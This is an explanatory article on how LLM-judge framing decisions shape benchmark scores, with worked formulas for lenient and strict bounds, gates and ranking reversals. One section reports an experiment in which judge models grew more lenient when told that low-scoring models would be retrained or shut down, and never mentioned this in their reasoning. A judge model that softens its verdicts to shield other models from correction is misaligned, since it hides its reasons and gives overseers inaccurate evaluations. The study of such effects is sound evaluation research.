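# How much a benchmark score depends on a language-model judge's framing decisions, and how to measure and report it

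## How a language model's verdicts become a benchmark score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to measure and compare AI models. Sometimes ordinary software can apply the rule. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, gives the usual cases: a program can find the chosen letter in a multiple-choice answer by matching a text pattern, and can check code by running tests on it. Research reports and advice are harder to score because good answers can take many forms, so many benchmark developers have a second language model read and grade each answer.

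That second model is the judge, also called a grader or autograder, and the model whose answers it grades is the candidate. *No Free Labels* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the judge receives a prompt with basic instructions, a required output format and sometimes a reference answer to compare against. The instructions often include a rubric, which is a list of criteria with descriptions of what meets them. The judge setup is the judge model together with its instructions, rubric, output format and settings. A verdict is the setup's output on one item.

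Using language models as judges is a recent practice. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,334 conference papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. Before 2023, fewer than 1% of the papers used a language model as a judge. In 2025, 46% did, slightly more than the 43% that used human graders.

### One item, from question to score

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 1,000 short factual questions, a cleaned-up selection from OpenAI's earlier SimpleQA benchmark. One question discussed in the paper asks how many UN Volunteers served worldwide in 2019. The reference answer is 8,282, and a candidate model answered 8,333. The judge receives the question, both answers, and about 1,100 words of instructions and worked examples, and must grade the candidate's answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

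The original SimpleQA instructions, in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), required a number to match the reference to its last significant figure, and the judge marked the answer 8,333 incorrect under that rule. Haas and colleagues replaced the rule with an acceptable range for each question. The range for this question is 8,199 to 8,365, so 8,333 is now correct.

A program next has to turn the judge's reply into data, a step called parsing. This can be difficult because judges do not always reply in the required format. In *SaaSBench* (2026), a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks, the judge must reply with a small structured record holding a score and a brief explanation. If the score lies outside the permitted range, the program moves it to the nearest permitted value. If the program cannot read the reply, it drops the criterion from both the points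 earned and the points available. Suppose a task has ten equally weighted criteria, and the candidate meets six and fails three, but the judge's reply on the tenth is unreadable. Dropping the tenth gives 6 out of 9, or 67%, while counting it as a failure would give 60%.

A similar choice arises when the judge gives a valid reply but cannot determine whether the answer meets the criterion. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes software that lets a judge return "cannot assess". Whoever runs the benchmark must then choose whether to count that verdict as a failure, as zero or as partial credit, or to leave it out of the score.

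Last comes the averaging. Where each task has several pass/fail criteria, *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that research everyday questions, uses a typical formula. Write $y_{q,r}=1$ if the answer to task $q$ passes criterion $r$ and 0 if it fails, and let $w_{q,r}$ be the importance that an annotator gave that criterion. The score on one task and the score on the whole set $Q$ of tasks are then

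$$s_q = \frac{\sum_r w_{q,r}\,y_{q,r}}{\sum_r w_{q,r}}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} s_q.$$

An answer that passes two criteria, with weights 3 and 1, and fails a third, with weight 2, scores 4/6 on its task. Every task counts equally in the final average, however many criteria it has, so the effect of a single verdict depends on the task it belongs to. In a benchmark of 100 tasks, one verdict moves the final score by 0.25 percentage points on a task with four equally weighted criteria, and by 0.025 percentage points on a task with forty.

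SimpleQA Verified uses a different formula, in which the distinction between a wrong answer and no answer matters a good deal. Haas and colleagues report the harmonic mean of two percentages, the share of all questions that the candidate answered correctly and the share of its attempted questions that it answered correctly. The harmonic mean is a kind of average that stays close to the lower number. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, attempted only 35.5% of the questions. It was right on 19.2% of the whole set and 54.1% of its attempts, which gives a score of 28.3. If the judge had graded some of its non-answers as wrong answers, the second percentage and the score would have fallen, even though the model's responses were the same.

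### Pass/fail grading, rating scales and pairwise comparison

In pass/fail grading, the judge decides whether an answer meets a stated requirement. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to grade AI agents that try to reproduce the results of machine-learning papers. One requirement, for example, is that the agent has trained a particular model further on a given dataset, with the settings listed in the paper's appendix. The benchmark has 8,316 such requirements for 20 papers. Each paper's requirements form a tree, and weighted averages at each level of the tree combine the verdicts into a single score.

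A judge using a rating scale gives a number instead. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, asked judges to rate the toxicity of sentences from 1 (harmless) to 7 (hate speech). Their example of a 4 in the instructions was a sentence calling Southerners too slow and polite to get things done. A scale can record degrees of quality that a yes or no would lose, but the judge must decide where a 4 ends and a 5 begins unless the instructions describe each level.

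In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the study that did most to establish the method, includes an example in which a user asks for three examples of how a central bank's bond purchases affect daily life. The judge, GPT-4, preferred an answer that described effects on interest rates, inflation and employment to one that repeated itself about the money supply. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, and sorting models by win rate gives a ranking.

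The number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the number of models, so ten models make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Judges also tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. To correct for this, Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison twice with the order swapped, and counted a win only if the same answer won both times. Rating each answer separately takes fewer judgements, but they expected such ratings to be less stable when the judge model changes.

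### Why judges replaced human graders

Benchmarks use language-model judges largely to save money and time. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared pieces of work from their own occupations, such as documents and spreadsheets, and each comparison took over an hour on average. For PaperBench, Starace and colleagues found that an expert needed tens of hours to grade one attempt at a paper, while their judge did it for about $66. Shorter items cost far less to judge. In *PlaylistEval* (2026), a benchmark of judges for very long video, 17 judges each scored 630 pairs for $340 in total, or about three cents a verdict.

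Older automatic methods worked poorly for open-ended answers because they mostly counted the words that an answer shared with a reference text. A correct answer in different words scored badly. RAND, the American research institute, gives the same two reasons for using language-model judges: expert grading is slow and expensive, and traditional automatic measures fail on open-ended tasks that need a rubric.

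Researchers have usually checked how well judges grade by comparing their verdicts with human ones and reporting the average agreement. Zheng and colleagues found that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. In GDPval, an automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% between experts, and Patwardhan and colleagues still recommended human grading. These comparisons treat agreement between humans as the upper limit, which seems reasonable when the question is whether a judge can stand in for one more human grader.

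Of the 679 papers in Yang and colleagues' collection that used a judge, only 254 (37%) explicitly compared it with human evaluation.

### Agreement, reliability and validity

Raw agreement can flatter a judge. If nearly every answer passes, two graders who each pass nearly everything will agree most of the time without reading a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by removing the agreement expected by chance:

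$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that two graders would reach if each kept its own pass rate but handed out passes at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, the judge and the human graders agreed on 96.2% of pass/fail verdicts, and their pass rates were 69.1% and 69.9%. By chance, both would pass an answer 0.691 × 0.699 = 48.3% of the time and both would fail it 0.309 × 0.301 = 9.3% of the time, so chance agreement, $p_e$, is 57.6%. Kappa is then (0.962 − 0.576) / (1 − 0.576), or about 0.91. The benchmark's rubrics help explain this high value, since graders check for things like computed values and required fields. If both had passed 95% of answers, chance agreement would have been 90.5%, and the same 96.2% agreement would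 have given a kappa of only 0.60.

The correction for chance agreement is often large. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judge models on MT-Bench, the set of open-ended questions that Zheng and colleagues introduced, and found that kappa was 34 to 41 percentage points below raw agreement for every model.

Test theory distinguishes reliability from validity. Reliability is how consistently a judge gives the same verdict when nothing relevant has changed. The simplest way to measure it is to rerun the same judge setup on the same answers. Validity is how well the verdicts measure what the benchmark's developers say it measures. A judge can be reliable without being valid. *Reliability without Validity* illustrates this with a judge that always prefers whichever answer comes first. Its verdicts would be identical on every rerun but would carry no information about quality.

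Agreement with humans is some evidence that a judge's verdicts are valid, but an average agreement rate doesn't show where the disagreements fall. Suppose two judges each agree with human graders on 95% of items. One might make scattered mistakes, some too harsh and some too generous, which would largely cancel in the final score. The other might pass every item of one particular kind that the humans would fail, which would inflate the score. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found a similar problem when they compared judges that graded whether answers to hard questions were correct. Judges with similar accuracy differed widely in how many of their errors were undeserved passes.

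### Framing decisions

Suppose that, under a medical benchmark's rubric, the judge must fail any answer that makes a false claim about drug X. A user asks about X, and the answer describes a different drug, Y, without mentioning X. Should the judge pass it?

Read literally, the criterion covers only false claims about X, so an answer about the wrong drug should pass because it makes none. But the rubric's author presumably wanted to catch answers that would mislead someone asking about X, and this answer may well do that, so it should fail if the criterion is read by its purpose. Both readings are reasonable, and the rubric's wording does not settle which one to use. A post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *not all judges are equal the letter vs the spirit*, reports a judge that took the literal reading and passed an answer of this sort.

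This is a framing decision, a choice about how to interpret the criterion, the task or the answer. Each such choice determines the verdicts on a whole class of items. It can be written into the instructions or left to the judge. Haas and colleagues specified in writing how far a number may differ from the reference answer. In the drug example, the written instructions don't settle the choice, so the judge model has to apply its own interpretation, and another judge model might apply a different one.

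Rerunning the judge may not reveal any of this, because a judge that takes the literal reading every time is perfectly reliable on these items. Whether its verdicts are also valid depends on what the score is supposed to mean. The literal reading is fine if the developers present the score as the rate of false statements about X. But if they present it as the rate at which people asking about X get a sound answer, every silent answer that passes inflates it. A reader who sees only the final percentage cannot tell how many such answers there were. One way to find out is to keep every candidate answer unchanged, rescore the benchmark with only the reading changed, and see how far the score moves.

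## Finding the framing decisions behind the verdicts

Rescoring a benchmark under a different reading requires first knowing which readings the judge has used. Much of this information is often already recorded, because in many setups the judge gives a short written reason with each verdict.

The researcher who reported the wrong-subject pass found it in those reasons while comparing two judge models and reading thirty cases by hand. The judge wrote that the answer failed to address the question and that there were "no claims about X to evaluate", but it didn't count this against the answer and passed it.

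### Reading the judge's reasons

Anyone who runs a benchmark can look for such cases deliberately:

1. Have the judge give a reason for every verdict, and draw a random sample that includes both passes and failures.
2. Mark each reason that mentions a fault and still passes the answer, and each reason that fails the answer over something the rubric doesn't ask for.
3. Group the marked cases by the question that the rubric leaves open.
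4. Write each question as a choice between two readings, precise enough that two people who apply the same reading to the same answer would reach the same verdict.

Thirty cases will usually reveal the common decisions but can easily miss the rarer ones. If a decision affects a fraction $f$ of the items, a random sample of $n$ contains at least one of them with probability $1-(1-f)^n$. For a decision that affects 5% of items, thirty cases give a 79% chance. At 2%, the chance is only 45%, and a hundred cases raise it to 87%. A decision that affects only 2% of items can still move a score by two percentage points, which may be enough to reverse the ranking of two models with close scores.

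A second language model can help read the judge's explanations. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) used GPT-4o to compare each verdict on a piece of code with the reason given for it and flag mismatches, such as a "yes" followed by a reason why the code is wrong. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) includes a similar auditor prompt, which counts a pass as consistent only if the explanation supports every required part of the rubric item.

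These auditors look for contradictions between a judge's reason and its verdict. In the wrong-subject pass, the reason supports the verdict, so an auditor would probably mark the case as consistent. To find framing decisions, the second model needs to check instead whether the reason mentions any shortcoming that had no effect on the verdict.

### Common kinds of decision

The table lists six kinds of decision that come up often, each written as a two-way choice.

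| Kind | Question left open | One reading | The other reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-answers | Does an answer pass if it avoids the question? | Pass, since it contains nothing wrong | Fail, since the user learned nothing |
| Partial compliance | Is meeting most of a requirement enough? | Pass if the main part is there | Fail if any part is missing |
| Fiction and quotation | Do harmful words count if a character or a quoted source says them? | Judge the words alone | Judge the use the answer makes of them |
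| Disputed harm | Whose standard applies? | One general standard | The standard of the country or product concerned |
| Task scope | How far does a requirement reach? | The answer as a whole | Every part of it |
| Consequences | Should the judge know what its verdict will lead to? | Tell it | Keep it uninformed |

Non-answers can distort safety scores as well as factual ones. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) asked three judge models to label answers "safe" or "unsafe" without defining either word. On two sets of adversarial safety prompts, HarmBench and WildGuard, the judges labelled at most 2.1% of refusals unsafe. On ordinary questions from MT-Bench, DeepSeek-V3 labelled 55% of refusals unsafe and Qwen2.5-72B labelled 77%. A formulaic refusal of an ordinary question poses little danger, so the judges probably used "unsafe" to mean something like "bad". An unsafe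 rate that includes such verdicts partly measures unhelpfulness.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) includes partial compliance and task scope among the judge errors it collects. One rubric required a coding agent to merge similar tests into a single test with varying inputs. GPT-5.4 passed an agent that merged some tests but left others repetitive. In another case, the judge accepted a report because its stated time frame was right, although some of its evidence fell outside that time frame.

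A third case is harder to call an error. The rubric required the agent to read a file before editing it, and the judge passed an agent that had edited a file it had just created, without reading it first. The paper counts this pass as a mistake. But an agent that has just written a file presumably knows what is in it, and another rubric author might have accepted that as meeting the requirement. The "correct" labels that researchers use to identify judges' errors can also depend on framing decisions.

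In fiction and quotation, the verdict can depend on whether the judge treats the words as the writer's own. A thriller may have a villain who describes a poisoning, and a news report may repeat a slur to condemn it. A judge that looks only at the words will fail both texts, while one that considers how the words are used may pass them.

Judgments of what is harmful can differ by place and by use. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) points out that a request about alcohol is unsafe in many Arabic-speaking countries and fine elsewhere. Accurate journalism has to describe violence and drug use, which a general-purpose chatbot may have to avoid.

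Some open questions have more than two readings, or no distinct readings at all. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes ambiguity, where there is too little information to settle on one interpretation, from vagueness, where it is unclear where to draw the line. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives an example of ambiguity from OpenAI's rubric for political bias, which relies on terms such as "legitimate viewpoints" that political traditions understand differently. A vague question needs a cut-off, like the acceptable ranges that Haas and colleagues set for numerical answers. The two-way choice is then between a strict cut-off and a lenient one, either of which a sensible person might pick.

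### Decisions that the reasons do not show

The last row of the table is the only one that concerns a choice outside the rubric. Developers make this choice when they write the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. Gupta and colleagues tested how much it matters. They prepared four answers to each of 380 questions: a good one, a subtly flawed one, a refusal and an overtly harmful one, for a total of 1,520 answers. Three judges each graded every answer under a neutral system prompt and under three others that added a short notice about consequences. One notice warned that models with low scores would be retrained, another that they would be permanently shut down, and the third that models with high safety scores would be released to millions of users. This produced 18,240 verdicts.

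The judges mostly became more lenient. On the two safety sets, the share of answers labelled unsafe fell most when a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 graded the subtly flawed answers to HarmBench questions. It labelled 33.1% of them unsafe under the neutral prompt and 23.3% under the notice about release to millions of users, a drop of 9.8 percentage points. Gupta and colleagues had expected that notice to make judges stricter. Averaged over all kinds of answer in both safety sets, the drops were between 2.2 and 3.5 points, depending on the judge and the notice.

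Each judge graded each answer only once per prompt, so some of this movement may be random, especially for DeepSeek-R1, which sampled with some randomness. Still, all nine averages moved in the same direction.

Reading the judge's reasoning would not have revealed the effect. Gupta and colleagues searched DeepSeek-R1's reasoning in 4,560 judgements for terms such as "retrain", "decommission" and "millions of users", and found no mention of the consequences. A keyword search can miss a paraphrase, but finding no matches at all suggests that a human reader would have found little either. To detect this kind of decision, evaluators need to run the judge with and without the notice and compare the verdicts.

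A judge can also trade off criteria without saying so. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks how to get to campus. Answer A names two ways to travel and mentions the cost. Answer B recommends one option in a few words. The rubric rewards all four qualities without ranking them. If A's two qualities are weighted 0.35 each and B's 0.15 each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are reversed, B wins by the same margin. A judge that names a winner here has added its own premise, and Pan and colleagues call this "silent value completion" when the judge doesn't declare the premise.

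The test used pairs of answers to simple generated tasks, such as arithmetic and unit conversion. GPT-6.1-sol, a recent reasoning model, was given the full text of the answers and a rubric with no rule for trade-offs. It did not state its premise in 29.8% of 400 presentations in which the criteria actually conflicted. The rubric itself is the place to look for these decisions. For each pair of criteria, the rubric's author can check whether one answer could do better on the first and worse on the second, and whether the rubric specifies which matters more.

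### Does a literal judge understate the failure rate?

The researcher concluded from the wrong-subject case that, in general, a judge that tends to apply its criteria literally will miss real failures, so the failure rate it reports is a lower bound on the true rate, while one that tends to follow their intent gives an upper bound. On this view, the tendency is a design choice that shifts the score in a known direction, unlike the noise that better prompts or more judges might remove.

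This seems right for answers that avoid the subject. It holds for a whole benchmark only if the literal reading never fails an answer that deserved to pass, and literal judges do fail such answers. In one case from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, an answer described GitHub's filters for code that matches public sources. Claude Opus 4.7 failed the answer for not explicitly calling the filter a necessary mitigation, although the reference label was a pass.

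Favouring a rubric's spirit over its wording can also make a judge too lenient. Another judge in the same collection set aside the rubric's explicit requirement and rewarded an answer for being in English because the user had written in English. A literal judge's failure count can be too low or too high, depending on whether it wrongly passes or wrongly fails more answers. If it wrongly passes eight and wrongly fails three, the count is five too low.

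A literal judge's errors depend largely on how the criteria are phrased, and most rubrics mix prohibitions with requirements. If the criteria are all prohibitions, such as "makes no false claim about X", the judge will tend to miss failures, because an answer that says nothing always passes. Requirements, such as "identifies the filter as a mitigation", will tend to make it wrongly fail good answers, which often use other words.

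The claimed upper bound has another problem. If a true failure is one that defeats the criterion's purpose, a judge that correctly applies that purpose reports the true failure rate. It overestimates the rate only when it adds requirements the criterion's author never intended.

In the stakes experiment, a single change also moved verdicts in both directions. On MT-Bench, after the warning about permanent shutdown, DeepSeek-V3 labelled as unsafe five fewer of the 80 flawed answers and nine more of the 80 refusals. Anyone reporting a bound therefore has to establish it separately for each decision, by checking that all the verdicts that decision changes move in the same direction.

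### When both verdicts are defensible

Some of the marked cases will be plain mistakes by the judge, but in others a careful person could defend either verdict. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call the latter "rating indeterminacy" in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. It occurs when the criteria allow several valid interpretations, so a rater may consider more than one rating correct.

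The usual way of validating a judge hides cases where more than one verdict is reasonable. Several people each give an item a single rating, and the researchers combine these into one reference label. Suppose five raters look at the wrong-subject answer and all think that either verdict is reasonable. Forced to choose, four of them pick "pass", so the reference label is "pass". A judge that fails the answer is then marked wrong, although every rater would have accepted its verdict. Measured agreement with people therefore depends partly on whether the judge settles open questions the way those raters happened to.

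Guerdan and colleagues propose letting raters select a response set, meaning every rating they find reasonable, instead of forcing them to choose one. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial language models, they used both methods to choose the best judge. The judges chosen with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets, so a developer who follows the standard forced-choice method can pick the wrong judge.

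A benchmark's author can also apply this idea on a small scale by going through the marked sample and writing down every verdict they would defend for each case. If only one verdict is defensible and the judge gave the other, the judge made an ordinary error. A case where both verdicts are defensible belongs on the list of framing decisions.

### Does writing the decision into the rubric settle it?

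The researcher who found the wrong-subject pass agreed that a rule to fail answers about the wrong subject would fix that case, but thought the same problem would recur at a finer level and perhaps be harder to see. This is plausible, because the rule doesn't settle whether an answer that mentions X in one sentence and then spends three paragraphs on Y is about the wrong subject.

A judge may also fail to follow the rule it is given. Alloula and colleagues asked 13 judge models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, to label user requests safe or unsafe under a safety policy, and then changed the policy. One variant made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. Another made any mention of a sensitive topic unsafe, even a request for self-harm resources. On 779 items in four languages, the new policies should have changed over 15% of the verdicts, but the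 judges changed only about 5% on average. Removing the original policy made almost no difference to their accuracy, which suggests that they had been applying a standard learned in training.

The judges could follow an unfamiliar policy when it didn't involve that standard. When told that only ball sports were unsafe, most of them labelled every sports-related item correctly. But the Claude models and a small model called Tiny Aya mislabelled 15% to 45% of the requests that were dangerous in the ordinary sense, which were safe under the sports policy.

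*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) reports an even weaker response. The study kept medical conversations and answers fixed and reversed the meaning of the criterion. The verdict reversed in only 16.8% of cases for answers from one model and 32.2% for answers from another. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model by current standards. Some of the unchanged verdicts may also have been right. For example, an answer that doesn't mention doctors fails both "advises seeing a doctor" and "advises against seeing a doctor".

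Newer reasoning models follow explicit rules much better, at least on clean inputs. Pan and colleagues gave judges only a list of which answer was better on each of five criteria, and told them not to name a winner when the criteria conflicted. Six judges with reasoning off still named one in 9% to 81% of conflicts, while three judges with reasoning on broke the rule twice in 9,720 judgements. But when judging real text, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 pairs of answers where four human raters had agreed that the criteria conflicted. It may have scored the individual criteria differently from the raters and so found no conflict, rather than ignoring the rule.

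Alloula and colleagues partly fixed this problem by using neutral labels. They kept the content of each policy but removed every reference to safety, and asked the judges to sort requests into class 1 and class 2. The judges then changed their verdicts more than twice as often as before when the policy changed, though still less often than they should have. A developer could try the same with the wrong-subject case. The judge would decide whether each answer makes a claim about X, without being told which is better, and the scoring program would decide whether answers that make no such claim pass.

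## Calculating how much of a score rests on one decision

If the judge records only whether each answer makes a claim about X, the scoring program can calculate the score twice from the same labels, once passing the answers that make no claim and once failing them. The difference between the two results is the part of the score that depends on whether those answers pass.

### Lenient and strict scores

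Suppose a benchmark has $N$ pass/fail items. Under either reading, $P$ of them pass and $F$ of them fail. The other $C$ items are contested, because they pass under the lenient reading and fail under the strict one. Four quantities follow:

$$\text{lenient score } L = \frac{P+C}{N}, \qquad \text{strict score } S = \frac{P}{N},$$

$$\text{contested fraction} = \frac{C}{N} = L - S, \qquad \text{dependent share} = \frac{C}{P+C} = 1 - \frac{S}{L}.$$

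The contested fraction is the number of percentage points the score would lose under the strict reading. The dependent share is that loss divided by the lenient score. The two can be very different when the lenient score is low. If the contested fraction is 10%, a score of 90% falls to 80% and the dependent share is 11%, but a score of 10% falls to zero and the dependent share is 100%.

The score will fall between $L$ and $S$ however someone settles the contested items, whether one by one or by rule. But these bounds cover only this decision, not the judge's plain mistakes or the other open questions in the rubric.

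### A ranking that reverses

Here are two invented models on a benchmark of 200 items.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear passes | 110 | 120 |
| Contested items | 30 | 8 |
| Clear fails | 60 | 72 |
| Lenient score | 70% | 64% |
| Strict score | 55% | 60% |
| Contested fraction | 15% | 4% |
| Dependent share | 21% | 6% |

Model A leads by six points under the lenient reading and trails by five under the strict one. Of its 140 lenient passes, 30 depend on a single decision. If the benchmark reported failure rates instead, as many safety benchmarks do, Model A's rate would be 30% under the lenient reading and 45% under the strict one. The same 30 items would then make up a third of its 90 strict failures. Anyone reporting a dependent share therefore needs to state which score it is a share of.

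Some rules fall between the two readings. One might pass an answer that admits to knowing nothing about X and fail an answer that changes the subject. If a rule like this allows a fraction $t$ of each model's contested items, the models tie when $P_A + tC_A = P_B + tC_B$, so the break-even point is

$$t^* = \frac{P_B - P_A}{C_A - C_B} = \frac{120-110}{30-8} \approx 0.45.$$

At that point both models score about 61.8%. Model A leads if the rule allows more than 45% of contested items, and Model B leads if it allows less. When $t^*$ falls below 0 or above 1, the same model leads under both readings.

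The formula also implies that if both models have the same number of contested items, the decision moves both scores equally and can't reverse the ranking. A benchmark can therefore have a large dependent share and still rank models the same way under either reading.

An intermediate rule may allow a larger share of one model's contested answers than of the other's, for example, if most of A's are honest admissions and most of B's are evasions. Even so, A can't fall behind if the rule allows at least 18 of its 30 contested answers, because A then has at least 128 passes, the most B can have. If the rule allows 10 or fewer, A can't get ahead. If it allows 11 to 17, the order depends on how many of B's eight contested answers it allows.

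### When verdicts change in both directions

So far the strict reading has only turned passes into fails. Many changes to a judge setup also turn some fails into passes, and the net change in the score then hides most of what happened. If $a$ items go from fail to pass and $b$ go from pass to fail,

$$\text{net change} = \frac{a-b}{N}, \qquad \text{change rate} = \frac{a+b}{N}.$$

Suppose a model has 140 passes out of 200. Under new instructions, 18 of the passes become fails and 12 of the fails become passes, which leaves 134 passes. The score drops only from 70% to 67%, but 30 verdicts have changed, as many as for Model A. About 13% of the original passes (18 of 140) are now fails.

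Taking the more generous verdict on every item gives 152 passes, or 76%, and taking the harsher one gives 122, or 61%, so neither 70% nor 67% is a bound here. A change like this often combines several framing decisions, for instance when new instructions are stricter about evasion and looser about wording. Separating the decisions would show which raise the score and which lower it.

The experiment by Gupta and colleagues provides a real example. In response to the shutdown notice, DeepSeek-V3 labeled five fewer flawed answers and nine more refusals "unsafe". The total number of "unsafe" labels rose by only four over 160 answers, but at least fourteen verdicts changed.

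*Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) studies Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a judge compares a candidate model's answers with a baseline model's. It reports both the change in the average score and the number of prompts whose outcome switches between a candidate win, a baseline win and a tie.

### Decisions that act as gates

Counting the verdicts that depend on a decision works when each verdict has the same weight in the score, but it can badly understate the decision's effect when a rubric makes one criterion a condition for the others.

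Maloo (2026), in *KWBench*, set up such a rubric for 223 professional tasks, which test whether a model notices what kind of problem it is facing. Each task has five mandatory criteria, five "good-to-have" and five "ideal". If the answer fails any mandatory criterion, the task scores zero. Otherwise the score is

$$0.40 + 0.35\,\bar g + 0.25\,\bar i,$$

where $\bar g$ and $\bar i$ are the fractions of good-to-have and ideal criteria that the answer meets. One good-to-have verdict is worth 0.07 of a task. One mandatory verdict can be worth about twelve times that, since answers that clear the gate score around 0.83 on average and would otherwise get nothing.

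Maloo found that answers with a score of zero still met roughly half of the other criteria, so such an answer would rise from 0 to about 0.70 if it passed the mandatory criteria. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the 16 models tested, scored 22.6%. Suppose that on ten tasks its answer scored zero only because it failed one mandatory criterion, and that a more lenient reading of that criterion would pass it. The model's overall score would rise by about 3.1 points, to 25.7%, and those ten verdicts out of 3,345 would account for 12% of the new score.

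The benchmark involves such a decision. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, is instructed to pass a criterion whose substance the answer addresses, even imperfectly. This lenient reading of partial compliance applies to the mandatory criteria too.

There is a good argument for the gate. One task asks for a performance improvement plan for an engineer who has already sued a former employer. A single badly chosen goal could give the engineer's lawyer something to use in court, and four well-written goals wouldn't make up for it. But the gate also makes the score depend heavily on a few verdicts, so how the judge reads those criteria matters far more than how it reads the rest.

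A contested gate can also have no effect, if the answer fails another mandatory criterion anyway. The safe method is to recompute each task's score under both readings and compare the credit. Let $\omega_i$ be the weight of task $i$ in the final average, $u_i$ its credit under the published reading and $v_i$ its credit under the other. Then

$$\text{dependent share} = \frac{\sum_i \omega_i \max(u_i - v_i,\,0)}{\sum_i \omega_i u_i}.$$

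The maximum keeps credit gained on some tasks from cancelling credit lost on others. With equal weights and pass/fail items, the formula reduces to the earlier one.

If an answer must pass every check on a list, a single failed check is enough to reject it. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested lists like this in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, using security reports about invented cloud systems. They had planted the flaws, so they knew which reports were correct. A rubric written by Claude Opus 5.5 passed only 2 of the 36 correct reports (5.6%). Nearly all the checks that failed correct reports were for things the task had not required, such as advice on how to fix a problem. When Asgari and colleagues kept all the judge's answers but allowed one failed check per report, 25 of the 36 passed (69.4%).

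When an answer must pass every check, small error rates compound. If each of ten checks wrongly fails 5% of correct answers, and the errors are independent, only $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, of correct answers will pass all ten.

Other rules limit how far a failed gate can lower a score. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 100 programming tasks, caps a task's score, for example at 0.60, when the solution fails a "blocker", instead of setting it to zero. Suppose a blocker has a weight of 0.10 and the solution meets every other criterion. Passing the blocker gives 1.00 and failing it gives 0.60, so the verdict is worth 0.40, four times its nominal weight. If the solution earns only 0.50 from the other criteria, the cap has no effect and the verdict is worth its nominal 0.10.

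Ordinary tests decide most of this benchmark's criteria, and the criteria graded by a language model carry 0.85% of the total weight. Unless one of them is also a blocker or gate, changing how the judge reads them can move a model's score by at most 0.85 points. Calculating this limit takes only the weights, with no rejudging. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, so the judge could not have reversed their order.

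Another option is to reduce the credit for dependent criteria without removing it. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for rubrics in which some criteria make sense only if another is met. For example, credit for using evidence well should shrink if the facts are wrong. When the prerequisite fails, the method keeps a fraction of the dependent credit, by default 0.6 for a weak prerequisite and 0.2 for a strong one. The table shows how much of a task's credit one verdict controls under each rule. It assumes a prerequisite and three dependent criteria of equal weight, and an answer that meets the three dependent criteria.

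| Rule when the prerequisite fails | Credit kept | Credit resting on the prerequisite |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 3 of 4 | 25% |
| Keep 0.6 of the dependent credit | 1.8 of 4 | 55% |
| Keep 0.2 of the dependent credit | 0.6 of 4 | 85% |
| Full gate | 0 of 4 | 100% |

Lv and colleagues used these rules to reward models during training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 72.6 on three benchmarks when trained with the softened rule, 66.4 with the plain sum, and 64.0 with full gates. Lv and colleagues argue that a full gate is brittle when the judge makes errors. That seems likely to hold for benchmark scoring too, although their experiments were about training.

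### When two decisions affect the same items

Suppose now that Model A's 30 contested items come from two decisions. One is whether to fail answers that evade part of the question, and the other is whether to fail answers that meet a requirement only partly. Ten answers have only the first fault, eight have only the second, and twelve have both. Any strict reading that catches a fault fails the answer. The four possible combinations give these numbers of passes out of 200:

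| | Lenient on partial compliance | Strict on partial compliance |
|---|---|---|
| **Lenient on evasion** | 140 (70%) | 120 (60%) |
| **Strict on evasion** | 118 (59%) | 110 (55%) |

How much of the 15-point drop is attributed to evasion depends on which decision the evaluator tightens first. Tightening the evasion decision first removes 22 passes, and tightening the partial-compliance decision then removes 8 more. In the other order, partial compliance removes 20 and evasion removes 10. The results differ because 12 answers have both faults and count toward whichever decision is tightened first.

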